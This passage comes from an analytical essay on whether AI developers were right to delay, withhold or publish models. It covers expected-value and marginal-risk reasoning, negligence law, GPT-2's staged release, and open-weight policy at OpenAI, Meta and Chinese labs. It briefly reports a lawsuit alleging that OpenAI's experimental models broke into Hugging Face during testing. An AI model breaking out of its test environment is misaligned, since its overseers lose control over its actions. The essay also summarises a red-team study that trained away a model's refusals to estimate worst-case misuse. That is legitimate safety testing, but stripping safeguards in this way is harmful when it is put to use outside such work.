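(The third row assumes that a safe model always passes. The last row assumes that hosted access to a safe model is as useful as having its weights, and that a dangerous one does 10 units of harm and no good before the developer switches it off.)

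Publishing at once has a positive expected value, but waiting for a good test is worth more than twice as much. Waiting is better here even if the test is poor, as long as it catches more than about 21 per cent of dangerous models. With hosted access, waiting has no advantage, because the developer can learn from the release itself and correct a mistake. The advantage of hosted access shrinks if attackers can do lasting damage before the developer notices, or if hosted access is much less useful than having the weights.

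A developer can also learn by letting others release their models first. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may have unfamiliar ones. A developer therefore has less to gain from waiting if its model resembles several that people have already used for a year.

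### A rival with a similar model

Developers often defend a release by saying that a competitor would soon have released something similar. This weakens the case for delay less than it may seem, because users also lose less by waiting when a rival's model will soon be available. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cuts the chance of harm from 20 to 10 per cent. Suppose a rival will release an equivalent model after two months. If safety improves evenly over the six months, a two-month delay cuts the chance of harm by 3.3 points. That averts 6.7 units of expected harm, while users lose 4 units of benefit, so the two-month delay is still worthwhile.

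If the six months are for a repair that protects nobody until it is finished, a two-month delay averts no harm and still loses 4 units, so the developer should not delay. If the rival has only an even chance of releasing its model after two months, waiting averts 10 units of harm on average against a loss of 8, so delay is worthwhile again. Reviewers therefore need to know how likely the rival's release seemed at the time and how long the defenders needed, not just that a rival did appear.

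A developer releasing weights might have estimated the time available from the usual gap between open and closed models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones. A rival's model is equivalent only if people can use it in the same way. If the rival offers hosted access with strong filters, publishing the weights of an equally capable model still adds risk.

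### Marginal risk

The difference that a release makes to what people could already do is called its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They applied the steps to two uses of open-weight models:

| Step | Searching software for flaws | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
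|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| Assess the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, protect systems in layers and pay people to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
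| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Open models let non-experts make vast numbers of images, including of specific people |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use models too | Some models run on a phone, so blocking them is generally not feasible |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will continue to misuse models already published |

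Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. These judgements were about the models of that time, so a developer releasing a much better hacking model in 2026 could not rely on the one about software flaws. The last step, stating assumptions, gives later reviewers something to check. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not completed all the steps. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

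The framework cannot settle a release decision by itself. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh marginal risk against benefits, consider the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The delay model addresses the first two, but no calculation can include a harm its author has not imagined, which is another reason to prefer a release the developer can reverse.

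The main criticism concerns the baseline that reviewers compare a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared new models with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster was 2 per cent before AI, each new model adds one percentage point, and a model may add no more than three. Every release passes if reviewers compare it with the previous model, and after ten releases the chance is 12 per cent. The fourth release would fail if they compared it with the world before AI, because the chance would have risen by four points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" scenario.

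*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that irreversibility also makes a hosted model an unreliable baseline for an open-weight one. The open-weight model's marginal risk might be zero on the day of release and substantial a month later, if the developer of the hosted model has withdrawn that model. By contrast, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave comparisons with existing models more weight than in its previous releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after release.

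Several companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to this kind of comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that strict safeguards on one model do little good if people can get the same help from another.

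Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would need to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work, and companies have difficulty measuring these things even for their own models. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second with the same fault will hurt more people because it has its own customers. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

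The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the argument more bluntly, comparing it to a laboratory excusing its poor handling of dangerous viruses because another laboratory is just as careless. One reader replied with a hypothetical calculation in which each of three developers has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is then 89.3 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two. The third developer adds less than three points only because the other two already make disaster very likely.

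Critics are right that small increases can add up to an unacceptable risk, but withholding one model that adds no risk would not reduce the total. A panel judging a single release should compare it with what people could have used instead, but if it is judging the industry, or a company's conduct over several years, it should compare the total risk with the level at a fixed earlier date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline is more consistent but could hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

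### How little one result proves

Suppose that before a release one party put the chance of serious harm at 20 per cent and another put it at 1 per cent, and no harm followed. The first party had given this result a probability of 0.80 and the second had given it 0.99. The result favours the second party by

0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.24

Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the second party a 55 per cent chance. If harm had followed, the evidence would have favoured the first party by 20 to 1. Longer records tell more:

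| Record of similar releases | Odds in favour of the 1% estimate | Chance that it is the better one, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harmless | 1.24 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 harmless | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |
| 10 harmless | 8.4 to 1 | 89% |
| 9 harmless and 1 harmful | 1 to 2.9 | 25% |
| 1 harmful | 1 to 20 | 5% |

It takes about 14 harmless releases to offset the evidence that one harmful release provides against the lower estimate. The table also assumes the releases are independent and equally risky. Ten models from one company, with the same filters and customers, provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

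Estimates of the risk of rare disasters are even harder to check. If one party puts the risk at 1 per cent per release and the other at 0.1 per cent, it would take about 330 harmless releases to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. No developer has a record that long, and nobody should want to wait for a disaster to settle the disagreement.

Reviewers can get more evidence from written forecasts of smaller events. Before a release, a developer could give probabilities that users will remove the safeguards within a month, that a rival will match the model within six months, or that a known criminal group will start using it. Ten such forecasts for each of five releases would give reviewers 50 results to score, even if no disaster happened. The scores would show whether the developer understood how people use its models, although a developer that forecasts common events well may still forecast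 rare ones poorly.

Even excellent forecasts do not guarantee good decisions. A company might correctly estimate a 20 per cent chance of harm and release the model anyway because the harm would fall on other people. Two parties with different forecasts may also have no reason to disagree about the decision. Suppose one estimates a 20 per cent chance of harm and the other 1 per cent. The harm would be a loss of 5,000 units, and a delay would halve its chance but lose 12 units. Even at 1 per cent, the delay would reduce the expected loss from harm by 25 units, so both parties should favour it.

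### What courts ask

Hand's rule comes from a 1947 American negligence case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. In negligence cases, courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. They do not usually require the person to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A developer that could foresee criminals using its model for fraud would not be excused merely because their particular method was new.

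The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* shows the limits of foreseeability. Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Doctors knew of the danger by the time the Court of Appeal decided the case in 1954, but the court found that the hospital had not been negligent because they had not known in 1947. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," Lord Justice Denning said. The mock jurors in the drawbridge experiment found it difficult to set hindsight aside, even after the judge warned them.

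Following common practice is not always a defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers who defend weak safeguards by pointing to equally weak ones elsewhere.

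Product liability law gives more weight to the outcome. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires an injured person to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Nagel thought this kind of strict liability might be useful in law but seemed irrational as a moral position.

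The directive still allows a development-risk defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, both when it put the product on the market and while it still controlled the product. In a 1997 case about a similar defence in the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge the manufacturer could have had access to, whatever the industry's usual practice. A developer would therefore have trouble using the defence on the grounds that it didn't know about a published attack. One that hosts and updates a model may also have to keep up with new research for as long as it controls the model. EU countries can restrict the defence. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

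California's lawsuit against OpenAI also depends heavily on what the company could have foreseen. The state sued on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warning signs and failed to follow its own policies. The case therefore concerns what OpenAI believed, what it checked and what procedures it followed, as well as the harm.

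The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for negligence. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

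Other laboratories face the same problem, which could support OpenAI's complaint of unfair treatment but also suggests that the general danger was foreseeable. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen this attack with the information it had in July is a narrower question, and later improvements do not settle it. The lawsuit concerns internal testing, so even a ruling against OpenAI would not directly determine when a company may release a model.

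### Questions to ask about a past decision

- What did the developer expect to happen, and did it write down probabilities before it decided?
- What else could it have learned at a reasonable cost, given the methods available then?
- How much harm could a delay have been expected to prevent, and what would users have lost in the meantime?
- Could the developer have reversed the release, or learned enough from a more limited one?
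- What could people already do without the model, and how soon did a rival seem likely to offer something similar?
- Who would have borne the harm, and did anyone without a stake in the release review the decision?
- Would the reviewer reach the same verdict if the outcome had been the opposite?
- How good are the developer's forecasts and decisions when taken together, including the ones that nobody remembers?

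## Was OpenAI right to hold back GPT-2 in 2019?

OpenAI did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", either when it announced the model on 14 February 2019 or in its updates that May, August and November. The phrase spread through the press. The Independent used it on 15 February in the headline of Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Seven years later, gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) and The Decoder quoted it as OpenAI's own words.

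What OpenAI wrote was more tentative. It feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", so it published only the smallest of four versions. It called this an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It gave no date for releasing the larger versions. Only in May did it adopt a policy of staged release, which it then followed to the end:

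| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version published | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### The argument at the time

The online magazine The Gradient published arguments on both sides. Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so governments have to restrict access. But people who know that software can alter photographs are harder to fool, and Zhang thought society had survived Photoshop because everybody knew about it. On this view, the more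 people who tried GPT-2, the better. Zhang also worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy, which would make research slower and harder to check. If OpenAI thought a delay was necessary, Zhang wanted it to commit to a release date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient that the main danger was volume. Companies and governments already faked public support by posting large numbers of comments, a practice called astroturfing. During an American dispute over internet regulation, the fake comments were recognizable by their nearly identical wording. GPT-2 could word each one differently. This is a good answer to the Photoshop comparison, because a reader who knows that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones.

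Howard saw merit in both positions and did not choose between them. He expected malicious use to come sooner if OpenAI released the model, and thought a delay would give people a few months to prepare. But he thought the most serious threat was a foreign government trying to influence an election, and such a government could easily afford to train its own model. Withholding GPT-2 would mostly keep it from small organisations, including some that might build defences, so he expected those defences to be weaker.

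Other experts thought the fuss was unnecessary. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that people could easily write fake news without AI. OpenAI had let the magazine try the program while refusing it to most researchers, which lent some support to the accusation that it wanted publicity. It probably did, since a public warning only works if people hear it. Zelikman even counted the attention as a benefit, because it might prompt legislation. Whether OpenAI wanted publicity is a separate question from whether the delay was a good idea.

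### Nine months of tests

OpenAI gave the larger models to four research institutions and asked them to study misuse. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. The Cornell team reported in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* that readers could notice grammatical or factual mistakes and still believe a story was genuine.

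The Cornell team also compared the three larger models. On a ten-point scale of credibility, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it gave the small size of that last gain as one reason. The larger gain had come with the 774-million version, which it had released in August. But people rated one story at a time, so the scores don't measure how cheaply someone could produce ten thousand passable comments, which was Zelikman's concern.

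A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models generated propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but it did not show that any had tried.

OpenAI also built a program to detect GPT-2's writing, and it caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. That isn't enough for a website to rely on. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. Of 10,000 posts, it will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be genuine. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, only about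 one flagged post in eleven would be genuine.

OpenAI also looked for real misuse. It found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of misuse, and concluded in November that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The full model was not yet public, so the lack of misuse up to then is weak evidence that it was harmless. The 774-million-parameter version is a better test because it was nearly as convincing and anyone could download it, but it had been out for less than three months.

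Most of these findings made GPT-2 look more dangerous. Readers believed its text, extremists could adapt it, and detectors were not good enough. OpenAI published it anyway. In August it had said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans, but it never specified in advance what result would make it stop. The tests informed other people about the risks, but they probably influenced the final decision less than the fact that other laboratories were catching up.

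### The copies

The day after the announcement, Howard had estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor in a month on eight graphics chips. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed that 80 chips could train it in a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight chips and do it for about $20,000.

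This was a good estimate. In late August, shortly after OpenAI's third release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google donated. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the collections they tested. They had tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers to clarify technical details, but had not succeeded.

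Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had earlier come close to publishing a copy of GPT-2. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he would release a full-size model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In a follow-up, *Addendum*, he thanked the people who had argued with him and reported that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's. He seems to have kept it back, since OpenAI wrote in August that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

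OpenAI therefore kept a model like GPT-2 from the general public for about six months. Zelikman had expected a copy within a few months, and Howard had expected one to take at least a couple of months, so OpenAI could have foreseen roughly how long its decision would matter.

### Was the forecast of misuse right?

OpenAI's announcement gave no dates for the harms the company feared. That day, however, Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if the technology matured, "and I'd give it one or two years", people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. This forecast of capability was right and even a little cautious, since the Cornell and Middlebury results suggest that GPT-2 was already good enough for some propaganda in 2019.

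OpenAI's warning was too early as a forecast of what people would do by early 2021, as Clark accepted in 2024. Clark is not an independent judge of OpenAI's work, but admitting a mistake is more believable than claiming a success. His view of the timing is also consistent with what OpenAI found in 2019. His view that the damage was smaller than feared is harder to check, because people running a successful propaganda campaign would hide their use of machine-written text, and the detectors of 2019 were not accurate enough to expose them.

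In May 2019 a developer named Adam King put the published versions of GPT-2 on a website, Talk to Transformer, where anyone could type a few words and get a continuation. OpenAI had still found no misuse by November. Clark thinks misuse had to wait for simple products such as ChatGPT, but GPT-2 already had one, so difficulty of use was not the only obstacle. The quality of the writing probably mattered as well. OpenAI had reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

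The more serious criticism is that OpenAI made its forecast with little evidence. It had compared GPT-2's news articles with real ones, which Clark thought helped the discussion, but he regretted that it had done no experiment to support its claim about impersonating people. OpenAI could have commissioned a survey like Cornell's before the announcement, at very little cost compared with training the model. Forecasting with so little evidence was a fault by the test of reasonable inquiry, but publishing the weights with as little would have been a worse one.

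### Was the delay worth it?

During the first six months, withholding GPT-2 could not stop a government or a large company from building its own, as both Howard and Zelikman pointed out, but it could keep the full model from spammers, pranksters and small political groups. It is uncertain how much harm they would have done with it, but they had access to the smaller versions and apparently did very little with them.

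Users did not lose much either. People built a code-completion tool, a grammar checker and other products on the versions OpenAI had published. The Gradient reported that Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, thought it had acted responsibly but was sad about the "tinkerers who could have built wonderful new applications" with the full model.

Suppose the full model would have been worth $500,000 a month more to its users than the smaller ones, so that a six-month delay cost them $3 million. If misuse by small groups would have done $50 million of damage, the delay had to reduce the chance of that misuse by more than six percentage points to be worthwhile. Nobody had measured any of these quantities, and in February 2019 someone who shared Zelikman's fears about astroturfing could reasonably have expected a reduction that large, while someone who agreed with Zhang could reasonably have doubted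 it.

Cohen was only partly right to object that withholding the model hindered defences more than it hindered copying. Cohen's reason was that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each of the four models, so researchers could train a detector on the full model's text without having the model. But they could not alter the full model and study the results, and detectors are less accurate on text from altered models. OpenAI's partners at the University of Texas were studying this problem, but other researchers had to wait.

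OpenAI could also have offered hosted access to the full model, as it did with GPT-3 sixteen months later. This would have let people learn what the model could do, as Zhang wanted. But running such a service takes money and staff, which may be why OpenAI, then a small laboratory, did not offer one.

The last two months of the delay are much harder to defend as a safety measure. From late August, anyone could download the Brown students' copy. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had published larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a complete example of a staged release. That example had some value, but the extra delay hardly protected anyone from misuse of GPT-2.

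Clark later suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired by provoking people to copy it. The Brown project, subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits this explanation, since the team wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to replicate. GROVER, another model on Clark's list, is a poor fit. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it to study fake news and how to detect it, and at first they withheld their largest versions too.

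Even if Clark is right, publishing GPT-2 in February would have given everyone the original six months sooner, though there might have been fewer copies. The copying also had a lasting side effect, because Gokaslan and Cohen had to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished training data and made their version, OpenWebText, public. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

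Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so quickly. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall. The $250 figure was somewhat too low for the time. Karpathy spent $672 reproducing GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight rented chips, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. But by January 2026 the cost had fallen to $73, or about $20 on spare capacity by gu-log's estimate, so Clark was wrong by a year or two at most.

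Falling costs are a strong argument against trying to withhold a model like GPT-2 permanently, but they matter little for a nine-month delay. At the average rate since 2019, the cost of a copy falls by about half in nine months, from $43,000 to $22,000. OpenAI's head start ended because a copy was already affordable in February 2019 and several groups wanted one.

### The precedent

OpenAI also wanted to give AI researchers practice in deciding what to publish. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Clark argued that if the field ever built artificial general intelligence, it would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create one because none existed. The Gradient defended OpenAI partly on similar grounds, arguing that researchers should debate what to publish when the stakes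 were modest, before they faced a more dangerous model.

Some people who doubted that the delay protected anyone still accepted this reason. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staged release wasn't much use for GPT-2 because the model was too easy to copy, but that future developers would now see staged release as an option. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry group to which OpenAI belonged, called the delay a useful experiment that had revealed many subtle problems.

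A few developers followed OpenAI's example straight away. The Allen Institute did so with GROVER, Hugging Face decided against releasing a large conversational model, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. But OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3, whose weights it never published. Developers kept the more general idea that they may limit access to a model because of what people might do with it.

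Holding back GPT-2 also made the next warning easier to dismiss. OpenAI warned of serious misuse, then published the model, and nothing dramatic followed, so to many people the warning looked like a false alarm. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark had all signed the GPT-2 announcement before moving to Anthropic. In *GPT-2*, a forum discussion that AbuAssar started in June 2026, a user called minimaxir thought OpenAI's caution had been fairer than Anthropic's, because in 2019 nobody yet knew what good text generators would do to society. The Decoder had favoured Anthropic because the company had evidence of real software flaws. Minimaxir was considering how much people knew about such models in general, while The Decoder was considering how much the developer could prove about its own model.

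OpenAI wrote that it was unsure about holding back GPT-2 and promised to review the decision in six months, which it did. The misquotation that it declared the model "too dangerous to release" makes the false alarm look worse than it was, because publishing the model nine months later then suggests that OpenAI either changed its mind completely or never meant what it said.

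## Were developers right to publish or withhold model weights?

After GPT-2, OpenAI published no weights for a language model for almost six years. Meta and several Chinese companies did publish theirs, so there is now a long record of both choices. OpenAI has since partly returned to publishing weights, and Meta closed its best models in 2026 before reopening them the same year.

### OpenAI becomes less open

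At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Musk defended openness as a safety measure. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as writing that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had it alone.

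Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. If safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI (2024) published this email along with Musk's reply, "Yup", but left out the end of that sentence. UPI (2024) quotes the full sentence, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

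OpenAI said on an early version of its mission page that it expected to keep some technologies private in the long term for safety reasons, but would not keep information private "for private benefit". It is fair to judge OpenAI's later release decisions by that standard.

OpenAI sold hosted access to GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the weights. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training compute and data. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*, Sutskever said the first priority was to stay ahead of competitors, a motive that is hard to distinguish from private benefit. When The Verge asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." In the same interview, excerpted on downes.ca, he predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing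 AI was unwise.

He made a narrower argument at Stanford that April. Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) summarises him as saying that openness stops power from concentrating in the hands of the people who build AI, but that publishing powerful future models would be irresponsible. He also said that current models were not that capable, so his safety argument applied mainly to models OpenAI had not built yet.

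Withholding GPT-4's weights is easier to defend than keeping its size and training data secret, because customers could still use the model and OpenAI could still correct mistakes. Knowing a model's size doesn't let anyone run it, so secrecy about such details protected the public much less than it protected OpenAI's lead. The secrecy also made the company's claims harder for outsiders to check.

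### OpenAI publishes weights again

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. At the end of the month a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights. Altman replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone there agreed and it was not the company's highest priority. eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* gives his full answer. In August OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

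Before publishing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous. Most safety tests of open-weight models had measured how often the published version refused harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the assumed attacker as someone with technical skill and a computing budget of more than $1 million, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on hacking challenges and on biology problems that it could use a web browser to solve.

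OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below its "High" level in biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was also weaker than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

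OpenAI's inquiry before releasing gpt-oss was much better than the one it made before announcing GPT-2. It had a threshold, and it tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated the added risk, since the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training. A less reassuring result was that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data and had not done so for o4-mini. The tests also could not cover techniques that people invent later.

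### What the Musk trial decided

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not produce a ruling on whether the company should have stayed open. His lawyer argued that it had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The jury never reached that argument. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. If he had sued in time, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and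 Brockman had violated it. Even a victory for Musk would not have shown that OpenAI should have published GPT-4's weights, because a promise can be unwise to make or to keep.

### Meta changes course twice

Meta announced its first Llama models in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. Within weeks, someone leaked them online. Meta then made open weights its policy and published several more generations of Llama for general use. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that the policy gave Meta influence over how other people built AI, while its rivals earned more by selling access.

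Meta's policy of publishing weights lasted until Llama began to disappoint. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, and Meta reorganised its AI laboratories. It withheld the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark, which worried developers who had built projects on Llama (*Life After Llama*). In August 2026 it published a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

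Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the larger release on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2, and runs on two desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training and reported that it met the thresholds in the company's own framework. Meta published detailed test results with the weights, but said the full evaluation report would follow soon. It should have published the full report first, because it cannot withdraw the weights.

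### The Chinese laboratories

By late 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Some Chinese companies had been publishing weights for years, while others started after DeepSeek's success. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu, for example, had kept its models closed but then published the weights of some of its best ones.

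Chinese companies can afford to give models away partly because they spend less on training them. DeepSeek disclosed that R1 cost $294,000 to train, and Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies reportedly spend. The comparison understates DeepSeek's spending, because the $294,000 covers only the reasoning training and leaves out the larger cost of the model R1 was built on.

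The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open weights help make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. The United States also has no legal means of regulating published weights.

But Beijing has become more cautious as the models have improved. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging three-level policy in which companies may freely publish models with basic capabilities, the government reviews the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive stay in China. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply to running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to giving foreigners hosted access to it, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid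 US rivalry* (2026). A week later, an account affiliated with state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

American officials considered restricting Chinese models that summer, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Some people expected them to respond to allegations of large-scale distillation by adding Chinese open-weight developers to the list of companies that Americans need a licence to trade with. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that officials had not done so by mid-October.

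### How far behind are open models?

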